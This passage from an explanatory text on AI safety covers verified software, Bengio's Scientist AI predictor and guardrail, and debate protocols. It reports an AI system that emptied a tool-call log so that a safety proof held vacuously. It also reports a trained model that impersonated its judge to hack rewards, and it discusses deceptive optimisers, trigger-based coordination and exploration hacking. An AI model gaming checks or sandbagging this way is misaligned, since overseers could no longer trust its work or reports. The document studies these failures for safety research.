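The layers beneath a framework are software too, so developers could replace some of these assumptions with further proofs. Until recently, such proofs took too much work for almost any team. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls access to the hardware and keeps programs apart. In 2009, its developers proved that about 8,700 lines of C code met their specification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) puts the effort at 20 person-years.

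DARPA, the American military research agency, tested such a kernel in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. Engineers rebuilt the software of a small drone and an unmanned helicopter around verified components, including seL4. Professional hackers then started with control of a less critical part of the helicopter's computer and could not reach the flight controls from there. The failed attack does not prove that the system was secure, but it tested the situation containment is meant for, in which one component is already hostile. HACMS engineers still had to choose a few components to verify, because verifying all the software would have cost too much.

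By 2026 AI agents could write most of such a proof. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a project in which agents verified xv6, a small teaching kernel. xv6 has 6,657 lines of code, a little less than seL4 had, and its proof has 1.6 million lines. That is about 240 lines of proof for each line of code, compared with about 23 for seL4. One reason for the difference is that the xv6 proof covers the compiled instructions the processor executes, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. A program called Rocq checks the proof, so nobody has to read it.

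In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced a much larger project, covering 123 open-source libraries. It started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that uses small test programs to feed libraries enormous numbers of semi-random inputs. Claude wrote proofs about 239 of these test programs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that each theorem states that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

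The theorems apply to single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory, running on RISC-V processors, which are much less common in servers than x86. They use a mathematical model of Linux. Where Claude found and patched a bug, the theorem applies to the patched version. The proofs don't cover parts of a library that the test programs never reach. They also don't establish that the library's output is correct, so an image library that displayed the wrong picture without crashing would satisfy its theorem.

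The work took a few weeks. According to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), on the Russian technology site OpenNET, the proofs total about 180 million lines, and Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the earlier testing had missed.

| Software | What the proof establishes | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel (2009) | The C code does what its specification requires | 200,000 |
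| xv6 kernel (2026) | The compiled kernel, and programs running on it, behave as specified | 1.6 million |
| 239 test programs for 123 libraries (2026) | No crash on any input under 64 megabytes | 180 million |
| Signal's messaging library (2026) | Secrecy and authentication properties of the compiled code | 6.5 million |

The "few weeks" and seL4's 20 person-years are not directly comparable, because never crashing is a much weaker property than meeting a full specification. The xv6 and Signal proofs are better evidence that AI can also prove demanding properties. For Signal, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves, among other things, that someone who steals a user's current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages. The proof applies to the unmodified code, under stated cryptographic assumptions.

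Work has also begun on the most common server processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers the behaviour of a complete x86 program running on Linux. ARIA is also paying teams to apply such methods to practical problems. All this makes it plausible that developers could one day verify most of the software beneath an agentic framework. But PocketFlow's theorem does not cover the Python runtime or the software beneath it, and the proofs about kernels and libraries concern other programs.

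### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, agree with Ammann that specifications and models have become the bottleneck now that proofs take less effort. The effort behind older proofs was some reassurance, since nobody would spend 20 person-years proving a trivial statement. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, adds that projects like seL4 had bugs even though reviewers examined them closely and other researchers built on them. With AI, people now produce far more proofs than reviewers can examine this closely. Keles would like people to name the properties that have been proved instead of speaking of "verified software".

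One of the two PocketFlow agents shows how a specification can fail. This agent looks up documents, and its program lists the ones it may read. The template for the safety policy had a place for tool calls but none for documents. Without access to the program, the AI system treated reading a document as a kind of tool call, and the proof established that the agent read only permitted documents. In a comparison run with access to the program, the AI system identified the mismatch and left the log of tool calls permanently empty. The rule that every tool call must be on the approved list was then true because there were no tool calls. The proof was valid and passed all three checks, but it guaranteed nothing about the documents. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each rule applies to something that can happen.

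ScienceToStartup summarises a 2026 evaluation in which Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of a set of programming problems. A stricter method, which compares each specification with a reference version, accepted 81.3%. Some of the rejected specifications may have been fine, since a problem can have more than one reasonable reading. But these were self-contained exercises with known answers, whereas developers who specify what an agent may do have no reference version to compare with.

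The large projects of 2026 dealt with this in different ways. The library proofs took their statements from existing tests. Such statements are easy to trust but require little of the code. For Signal, an AI agent wrote the specifications under human guidance, and the proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, including a description of the processor. Those lines equal 0.4% of the length of the proofs but would fill a book of about 500 pages.

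Developers can also test a specification. In the project with Theorem, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it follows a formal specification of the language. The proof would mean little if the specification were wrong, so the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases and that the exceptions were known edge cases. Widely used specifications can contain mistakes too. The xv6 project found a bug in the formal model of the RISC-V processor, as well as 11 in the kernel.

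These precautions work best against honest mistakes. A misaligned system could leave something out of a specification on purpose, just as it could leave rain out of a world model. Hiding the code from it would not prevent this, because the specification still depends on the model that writes it. In the PocketFlow project, an AI system also chose the deliberate mistake that tested each specification. More generally, security analysis used to assume that the thing under analysis took no part in the analysis (Dykstra, 2026, *Accountable partial understanding*). PocketFlow can avoid this problem by having a person write the policy, which has only three rules.

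### Advice that people follow

Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their guarantee, because a policy can refer to the kind of action, its details and the state of the system, but not to what the model's words mean.

Suppose a policy allows an agent only to read files in one folder and write a report. If the report wrongly advises a hospital to switch suppliers for a drug, and the hospital does so, patients may suffer even though every action the agent took obeyed the policy. Effect exclusivity holds here only if we don't count what people do after reading the report. A stronger proof about the framework would not help, because the framework worked as intended.

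Requiring a person's approval doesn't remove the difficulty. In one of Dykstra's examples, a coding agent finds a security flaw, writes a patch and submits it to a human reviewer. Verified software could ensure that no patch goes into use without approval, but the reviewer may be relying on the agent's own explanation of the patch. Dykstra warns that plausible explanations can take the place of evidence. In this case the reviewer could demand a machine-checked proof that the patch has a property the reviewer chooses, and would then need the explanation less. No comparable check exists for advice about suppliers, lawsuits or military strategy.

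Proofs can still limit the harm from bad advice when a person has to act through a machine. If engineers proved that an insulin pump never delivers more than a certain dose per hour, that limit would hold even if an AI system persuaded the patient or the doctor to ask for more. But the limit would have to be high enough for the patient who needs the most insulin, so a dose below it could be dangerous for many other patients.

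## A predictor designed to have no goals

Even with a verified limit on what a machine can do, an AI system can still mislead the people who take its advice. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, wants to remove its reason to do so. His Scientist AI would estimate how likely statements are to be true, and would be trained to have no preference about what happens when people read the estimates.

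Researchers have long considered building an "oracle", an AI system that only answers questions. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that even a perfectly isolated oracle affects the world through its answers, and that a skilled one might persuade its controllers to give it more control. One of the paper's designs therefore lets the oracle choose only from a limited set of answers that people already believe to be safe. This protects against an oracle that is trying to escape, but also makes the oracle much less useful. Bengio hopes instead to train a system that isn't trying to escape.

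The proposal developed over two years. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) showed how a predictor that is unsure which theory of the world is true can still bound the risk of an action. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Scientist AI as an alternative to AI agents. It could help scientists with research, check the actions that other AI systems propose, and help researchers build more capable systems safely. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it (Booth, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*, 2025). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, June 2026) gave a detailed argument for its safety.

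The argument for this design starts with how training might give today's AI systems goals that nobody intended. A language model first learns to continue text written by people, who have goals and sometimes deceive one another, so it also learns to imitate goal-seeking and deception. Developers then reward the answers that people like. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes this as training models to "care" about the consequences of their outputs, and gives sycophancy as one result. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into the means to affect the world, the pursuit of goals, and intelligence. The design it proposes limits the first two but not intelligence.

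### What people say and what is true

The central component, called the Predictor, takes a question y and a context x and returns the probability that y is true given x. Bengio and colleagues want to train it on records that separate claims from facts. If a website says the Earth is accelerating upwards, they would record that the website made this claim on that date. They would record only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as facts.

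The Predictor must still estimate whether the claims are true. For each recorded claim, a second component, the Explainer, must propose "the claim is true" as one possible explanation of why someone made it, and the Predictor must give that explanation a probability.

Suppose that one new drug in ten works, and a company announces that its drug does. If the company would make this announcement 90% of the time whether or not the drug worked, the probability that it works stays at 10%. An independent laboratory then reports success. It does so for 80% of the drugs that work and 5% of those that don't, so the probability rises to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.045), or 64%. A language model trained on the company's press releases would learn to write that the drug works, whereas the Predictor would learn that the company says so and would answer separately whether it does.

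The ideal answer to every question is the Bayesian posterior,

P(y | x, D)

where D stands for all the records. It also depends on a prior, which gives each possible theory of the world a weight before any evidence and favours simple theories. Once developers fix the prior and the records, each question has a single right answer, which leaves no room for choosing answers for their effects. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it approximates these answers. An honest predictor can still be wrong, because the records may be incomplete or the prior poor.

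They expect the Predictor to learn facts and not just opinions because a single fact can explain both what many people say, in many languages, and what instruments measure. But a widespread mistake can also explain what many people say, so this works best where measurements can expose the mistake. The paper treats this expectation as an assumption to test, for example by asking the same question in both forms ("is it true that..." and "would this author say that...") and comparing the answers.

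Bengio told 80,000 Hours that training an honest system requires changing only the training objective and the way the data is processed, but both changes are large. The paper states what the sorting of claims and facts must achieve but doesn't provide an algorithm for it. It also says that the Predictor should not start from an existing language model, which is the usual starting point for developers.

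### Training that ignores consequences

Suppose a developer releases two versions of a forecasting system and keeps the one whose forecasts come true more often. If one version's forecasts of unrest cause unrest, they will come true, and the developer will keep that version. The developer will then have rewarded the system for causing unrest without intending to.

Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to be "consequence-invariant". Developers must not reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor based on what happens, or what they expect to happen, when people use its answers. They may train it to predict those consequences, including whether a particular answer would cause harm. They may also record what happens after release and train a later version on those records.

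The formal definition requires training to treat a Predictor the same way as a counterpart for which futures that were equally likely beforehand have been swapped. One such swap reverses the result of every future coin toss. In the paper's example, a point on a line moves left or right at random, and published forecasts shift the odds. If a forecaster has this left-right symmetry, any pull towards +5 on one side comes with an equal pull towards −5 on the other, so it cannot steer the point to +5 from every position. It could still steer the point to 0, because the mirror image of 0 is 0. The symmetry therefore rules out only some goals, and the paper does not show how many in a realistic case.

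### The argument that dangerous predictors are rare

A trained Predictor's answers never match the ideal ones exactly, so Bengio and colleagues ask how likely training is to produce a Predictor whose errors are dangerous. They assume that an ordinary program, the guardrail, controls what leaves the system. Before releasing an answer, the guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the probability of some specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase is too large, the guardrail withholds the answer. A Predictor counts as dangerous if it would cause too much harm even with this guardrail in place.

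The argument covers only harms that require many coordinated errors. In one of the paper's examples, the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might take 100 wrongly approved replies per user, or 10,000 errors in all. If one Predictor in 100 would make any particular error, and the errors were independent, the share of Predictors that would make all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

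An appendix uses geometry to make a similar point and explain in what sense dangerous predictors are exponentially rare. It treats a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each possible question. If there are a million questions, 10,000 of which matter for the harm, an arrow pointing in a random direction has on average 1% of its squared length in those 10,000 dimensions. The chance that it has 2% or more is below 10^−849.

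For the theorem, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands, so that those in a band are about equally far from the ideal answers. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share within a band. At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

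If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. With the same R, a C of one trillion would make the bound 1, which guarantees nothing. The proof adds up the bands, and the paper acknowledges that the theorem is algebraic once one assumes a limit on C. Nobody can calculate C or R in practice.

The case for a small C is that training contains no signal pointing towards harm, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. The case for a small R is that harm takes many coordinated errors, but a single cause can produce them. Suppose one random Predictor in a million has a faulty rule that rates every friendly reply as safe. That rule could produce all 10,000 errors in the chatbot example, so the dangerous share would be about one in a million, not 10^−20,000. The paper calls the smaller figure illustrative and does not assume independence.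 It also warns that its geometric estimate can collapse if the harmful errors lie in directions that hardly affect the training objective.

Even if C × R is small, the guarantee depends on further assumptions:

- The prior and the records are neutral. Nobody has chosen them so that the ideal answers lead to harm.
- The records reveal the relevant dangers, because the theorem measures harm by the ideal answers and not by what really happens. If nothing in the records suggested that a roof drains into a water tank, a Predictor that ignored the roof would count as safe.
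- Someone has specified the harm well enough for the guardrail to ask about it.
- Giving no answer is the safe choice, which is not true for every application.
- Answers that are acceptable one at a time are also acceptable together. If 1,000 answers each raise the logarithm of the odds of harm by 0.01, and these effects add up, the odds grow about 22,000-fold. A risk of one in a million becomes about 2%.

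The paper also excludes honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, questions written to fool the Predictor, and interactions between several Predictors. A simpler result does not depend on the assumption about C. With unlimited computing power, the Predictor approaches the ideal answers and becomes as safe as they are. This result still requires the guardrail to be safe when it uses the ideal answers, and it does not establish how much computing power would be enough.

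LawZero presents *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as a formal safety case, although the paper sets out requirements for a system that no one has built yet.

### How cautious the guardrail should be

A Predictor that gives some weight to several theories leaves the guardrail with a choice about how to combine them. Suppose an AI agent proposes an action, and three theories fit the evidence so far. The first has a weight of 0.90 and puts the probability of harm at 0.001. The second has a weight of 0.09 and puts it at 0.02. The third has a weight of only 0.01 but puts it at 0.8. The average, weighted by how credible the theories are, is

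0.90 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.0107

About three-quarters of this comes from the least credible theory. A more cautious guardrail would exclude theories below some credibility cut-off and use the highest probability of harm among the rest.

| Rule | Estimated probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Weighted average | 1.1% |
| Worst theory with a weight of at least 10% | 0.1% |
| Worst theory with a weight of at least 5% | 2% |
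| Worst theory with a weight of at least 1% | 80% |

A guardrail that blocks any action with an estimated risk above 5% blocks this one only under the last rule. The evidence and the theories are the same in every row, but changing the cut-off from 10% to 1% multiplies the estimate by 800. With the 10% cut-off, the rule meant to be cautious gives a lower estimate than the average.

Bengio and colleagues proved in 2024 that a rule of this kind gives a guarantee if the cut-off is low enough. (Their version compares each theory's weight with the total for that theory and all those ranked above it, which makes no difference to the figures in the table.) Let p be the weight that the true theory had before any evidence, and let δ be the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If the cut-off is below δ × p, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory never drops out of consideration.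 The highest probability of harm among the remaining theories is then at least as high as the true probability of harm. The guarantee holds because misleading evidence has at most a δ chance of ever reducing the true theory's weight below δ × p.

This condition is hard to meet. For a 95% guarantee, δ is 0.05, so a cut-off of 1% is low enough only if p, the true theory's starting weight, is above 20%. A cut-off of 5% is never low enough, since p would have to exceed 100%. The developer does not know which theory is true, and so does not know p. If p were one in a million, the cut-off would have to be below one in 20 million. With a cut-off that low, the guardrail might find a theory that predicts disaster for almost anything an agent proposes.

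In the 2024 experiment, a simulated agent chose among ten options for up to 25 rounds, and a reward above a certain limit caused an explosion that ended the game. The agent started with 1,024 equally weighted theories about the rewards, so a 95% guarantee required a cut-off below about one in 20,000. With cut-offs near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every option, so there were few explosions but also little reward. Explosions were frequent with cut-offs near 1. At cut-offs in between, the guardrail performed much like one that used the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The paper lists excessive caution as an open problem and suggests that a mentor could show the agent which actions are harmless.

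### Predictions that change what they predict

People who trust the Predictor may act on its answer and so change the outcome. Suppose depositors watch an AI system's forecast of a run on their bank. If it announces a probability below 50%, most of them stay calm and the true probability is 20%. If it announces 50% or more, many rush to withdraw their money and the true probability is 99%. Both "20%" and "99%" are then accurate forecasts. A system rewarded for accuracy after the event would do better by announcing 99%, because a nearly certain outcome is easier to predict, and its announcement would cause the run.

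Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor never makes this choice. They treat the release of a forecast as an action whose effects the Predictor can estimate, and look for a number q that satisfies

q = probability of the event, given that the system announces q

If several numbers qualify, the program around the Predictor picks one using rules that people have written and checked, such as picking the number that leads to the least harm. Here it would announce 20%.

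There may also be no such number. Suppose a forecast of 50% or more prompts the central bank to step in, which cuts the probability of a run to 10%, while a lower forecast leaves the probability at 80%. Every forecast is then wrong. The best is just under 50%, which is still off by about 30 percentage points. In such cases, the paper would have the program release the closest match, but the program could also withhold the forecast.

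In 2025 Bengio and colleagues had suggested a simpler remedy, asking what would happen in a world where the AI system does not exist or has no influence. This breaks the loop, but the answer may be of little use to someone who wants to know what will happen after the announcement. The later approach answers that question, but whoever writes its rules for choosing among accurate forecasts is also choosing among possible futures, because the chosen forecast affects what happens.

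### An agent inside the Predictor

Removing rewards for consequences removes the most direct way for a predictor to acquire unwanted goals. But training might still produce a learned optimiser with an objective that nobody meant to reward, like the maze program that headed for red objects. If that optimiser were deceptively aligned, it would predict accurately during training to protect its objective.

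Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network, whatever its internal workings, would be dangerous only if it made coordinated errors about harm. They add that Predictors that make such errors are rare and that training does not select for them. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes long plans harder. But copies of a network can coordinate without memory if they all respond to the same trigger, such as news from after training. Training can check only a sample of questions, so it might never penalise errors that occur only in response to that trigger.

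The paper suggests a way to test the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare. Developers could train many Predictors from different random starting weights, then search for dangerous ones among those that score about equally well. Finding many would refute the claim, but the search could not prove it even if it found none.

A network may also hold information that its answers do not reveal. Researchers call the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge". Bengio and colleagues would ask the Predictor whether a statement is true, not what a person would say about it, and have the Explainer list the intermediate statements behind the answer. The Predictor gives each of these a probability, and training penalises inconsistencies among them. To give a false reassurance, the Predictor would therefore have to assign wrong but consistent probabilities to a chain of statements.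 Bengio and colleagues concede that a network could still hold information that it never expresses in words.

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that the system may withhold knowledge but will not lie, and that this is enough for safety. Whether it is enough depends on how the missing knowledge affects the answer. A guardrail will block a dangerous plan if the Predictor is unsure and puts the risk at 40%, but will let the plan go ahead if the Predictor puts the risk at 1%. The 2026 paper argues that overconfident answers become vanishingly rare as computing power grows, but this applies only to the questions the system typically meets.

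The data can also leave the meaning of "harm" unclear. As long as a sensor records every harmful event correctly, "harm occurred" and "the sensor recorded harm" fit the evidence equally well. The two interpretations give different answers only when someone tampers with the sensor. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues pointed out that a guardrail with a low enough cut-off would keep both interpretations, and so could block the first attempt at tampering if the correct interpretation counts tampering as harm. But a low cut-off also leads to the excessive caution seen in their experiment.

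The 2026 paper reports no experiments. LawZero has separately tested whether ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion weights can detect changes to their own activations. The team disturbed a model's activations at one sentence, either by blanking some of them out, as in a common training technique called dropout, or by adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence had been disturbed. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples in the prompt to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. A model might therefore be able to recognise training from its own activations, even if the text gave no clue. These results suggest how difficult the problem is, but they don't show whether Scientist AI would solve it. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which LawZero described as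 essential for training and evaluating core components at scale.

### An agent built around the Predictor

Anyone with access to a good predictor can use a short program to build an agent that pursues a goal, even though the predictor itself has none. The program lists 1,000 possible next steps, uses the predictor to estimate the probability that each will lead to the goal, carries out the most promising one, and repeats.

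Bengio and colleagues accept this, but argue that the goal would at least be written in code that people can read, and that the guardrail would check each action. This is an advantage over a goal hidden in billions of weights, if whoever writes the code wants others to check it. The theorem covers only the Predictor, and they leave the safety of agents built on it to future work. If developers also trained the Predictor on the results of the agent's actions, perhaps to keep up with competitors, they would violate the requirement that training ignore consequences, and the argument would no longer apply.

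An agent is also harder for the guardrail to control, because it searches for plans that the guardrail will approve. If the guardrail wrongly approves one dangerous plan in 1,000, an agent that proposes 10,000 dangerous plans will get about ten through, even if the Predictor's errors are accidental and uncoordinated. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues listed this as an open problem, because an agent might learn to exploit weaknesses in the program that estimates the risk.

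## Debate between AI systems as a source of guarantees

Scientist AI is meant to have no reason to mislead people, whereas debate trains AI systems to win a game intended to make telling the truth the best strategy. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge. Each system answers a question, the two take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. A system that loses whenever its opponent exposes a falsehood does best to open with the truth, so after training, people can use the opening answers without holding a debate.

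Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge does not have to think of passports, and nobody has to list everything relevant about the two places, because skilled debaters focus on the point that decides the question.

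Any guarantee from debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test in each setting. In their small experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal. That setting favours honesty because a debater can choose a misleading pixel but cannot fake one.

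### A debate about sixteen numbers

A judge can also settle a dispute about a calculation far too long for the judge to carry out. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice says there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must give a count for each half of the range, and Bob then challenges one half.

| Range in dispute | True count | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Bob challenges |
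|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 6 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 2 | 3 | 2 and 1 | 9 to 12 |
| 9 to 12 | 1 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 9 to 10 |
| 9 to 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 9 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 9 is prime. The judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3, and Bob wins. The judge only had to check that each pair of counts added up and that one number was not prime. If a total is wrong, at least one of the two counts that make it up must be wrong too, so Bob always has a wrong count to challenge. If Alice had said six and answered honestly throughout, every challenge would have failed. Doubling the range adds only one step, so a dispute about the first million numbers takes about 20 steps.

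The general theorem covers PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For every such problem, some polynomial-time judge reaches the right answer when both debaters play optimally in a debate of polynomial length. A judge who can only check one system's answer and its supporting evidence is limited to the class NP, which most computer scientists believe is much smaller. The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power, and that the judge makes no mistakes.

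### Debaters with limited time

Bob can play the prime-counting game well only if he knows which of Alice's counts is wrong, and finding out takes an enormous calculation when the range is large. If the honest debater needs more computing power than the dishonest one, training may reward dishonesty. To avoid this, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed debates that an honest debater can win with little more work than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power (*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, 2023).

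In their simplest version, Alice writes out the whole calculation, Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the calculation has T steps, the honest debater's work grows as T log T, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with T at all. The theorem assumes that:

- a person could have checked the whole written argument, given enough time;
- the debaters can predict accurately how people would judge each step;
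- people always give the same judgement on the same step;
- the judge can question separate copies of each debater that cannot communicate with one another.

People do not always agree, so another theorem allows human judgements to vary. In the paper's example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves one out and estimates a 75% probability that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob challenges the estimate, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%.

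This version also requires that the conclusion not be too sensitive to individual judgements. If the probability of every judgement shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer must shift by no more than K points. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, and repetition can push this towards 100%. The number of human judgements grows as K² but does not grow with the length of the argument. However, with K equal to 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. Nobody could run the protocol as written, but the theorem is useful for showing how the number of judgements grows.

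Competition may not be necessary for this kind of efficiency. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols in which a single system convinces the judge. But if the full argument must be written out, as in the 2023 theorems, the method cannot cover conclusions that a system reaches without an argument a person could follow.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debaters can avoid writing everything out by splitting a claim into subclaims and debating only one of them, as in the prime-counting game. But this allows a trick that came up in experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater splits a false claim so that one of the parts must be false but nobody can tell which. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem.

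Suppose one debater, Alice, claims to the other, Bob, that RSA-2048, the number from Christiano's example, is prime. Both can use a quick test to find out that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. Alice divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, but Bob would have to factor the number to identify it. Alice doesn't know which one is false either, so she can make the argument with almost no effort. If Bob picks ranges at random and Alice splits each into ten again, the chance that his range still contains the factor after six rounds is one in a million. Training would need about a million debates for Alice's false claim to lose once.

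In this case Bob could show the judge the quick test, if the rules allowed it, but there may be no quick test for other false claims.

### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice, the prover, still splits the claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, now only has to say how likely they are to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the next round examines that subclaim. Her payoff is proportional to Bob's error, and is negative if she gets the direction wrong. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

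Bob no longer needs to know which of Alice's ten claims, one for each range, is false. He can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim then has a 90% probability of being true, even though the number is certainly not prime. If Alice picks a range and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero.

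A dishonest Bob can use the same reply against a true argument. Suppose Alice's argument has 100 correct steps and the conclusion depends on every one. Bob can claim that exactly one step is wrong but that he doesn't know which. He is completely wrong about the conclusion, but his estimate for each step is off by only one percentage point, so Alice can earn very little by exposing him.

The theorem therefore requires arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim is answered wrongly with probability at most ε. For the chain of 100 steps, ρ is 100. In the paper's contrasting example, two-thirds of studies support a drug, and the claim is that most do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is only 4.

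If each split produces q subclaims and the splitting goes d levels deep, the main theorem establishes two things:

- **An honest Alice can win.** Suppose that on all but a share γ of questions, she can correctly answer the question and every subclaim, and that on all but a share γ her arguments are ρ-stable. Then on at least 1 − 2γ of questions she can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however powerful Bob is.
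- **A dishonest Alice earns less.** For any strategy she uses, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a small tolerance. Bob's size is at most proportional to q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question, and he may consult Alice's own network at each step.

The limit on a dishonest Alice holds whether or not her argument is stable. If it is unstable, she loses on average even if it is true, which makes the system less useful but not less safe.

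Alice therefore answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly if training reaches an equilibrium in which Bob plays almost the best possible reply to her and she could not do much better by changing her strategy. The assumptions about her knowledge and the stability of her arguments may each fail on at most a share ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, and the equilibrium has to be about as exact. With ε at 1%, ρ at 4 and five levels, more than 95% of answers are guaranteed to be right, but each assumption may fail on only about one question in 410,000. The 1/η² in the formula for Bob's size is then about 170 billion.

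The guarantee is average-case, so the verdict in any particular debate may be wrong. The proof also constructs Bob with a procedure that needs the right answers, so it shows that a good enough Bob exists but not that training would find him. Proofs also need checking. The paper's main theorem was originally wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version contains the new proof.

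### From the theorem to a trained model

Debate is an important part of the research agenda at UK AISI, which also includes the question about backdoors described earlier. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what a developer would have to establish before relying on it. (Irving, a co-author of the sketch, later announced in *Reflections on AISI* a move from the Institute to a new alignment nonprofit.)

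The sketch imagines an AI company using a slightly superhuman agent for AI research. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the data centre. The main danger is sabotage, such as faked results. The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the model close to the best possible play in the debate game.
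2. A model that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. That share stays below some ε while the model is in use.
4. The model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome with an error rate of ε.

Feakins and colleagues object that developers write safety cases too late. That objection applies less to this sketch than to most, because the sketch's main evidence is theory about how to train the model.

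Exploration hacking could make the claim about training fail. For example, Bob might never try an argument that would expose a certain kind of falsehood, and the rewards would then level off as if training had reached an equilibrium. One proposed check is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, Bob has probably not missed much, unless he is still holding back. Another idea is to use the kind of explanations of the network's internals that ARC is looking for to predict whether training stopped at a true equilibrium.

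There is no reliable method yet for telling whether a model is passing up substantial reward. Buhl and colleagues are still hopeful because this problem is better defined than detecting scheming, since the developer doesn't have to find out the model's goals.

### What happens when developers train with debate

Even without exploration hacking, a model may learn in training to win debates in ways that have little to do with the truth. The best recent evidence comes from a Google DeepMind study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with a weaker model, Flash Lite, as judge. The judge stayed fixed, and they used the correct answers only to measure the results.

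When the model answered alone, it learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When a second copy of the model criticised each solution and earned whatever reward the first copy lost, the judge remained about as reliable as before. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without the correct answers would not know when to stop training.

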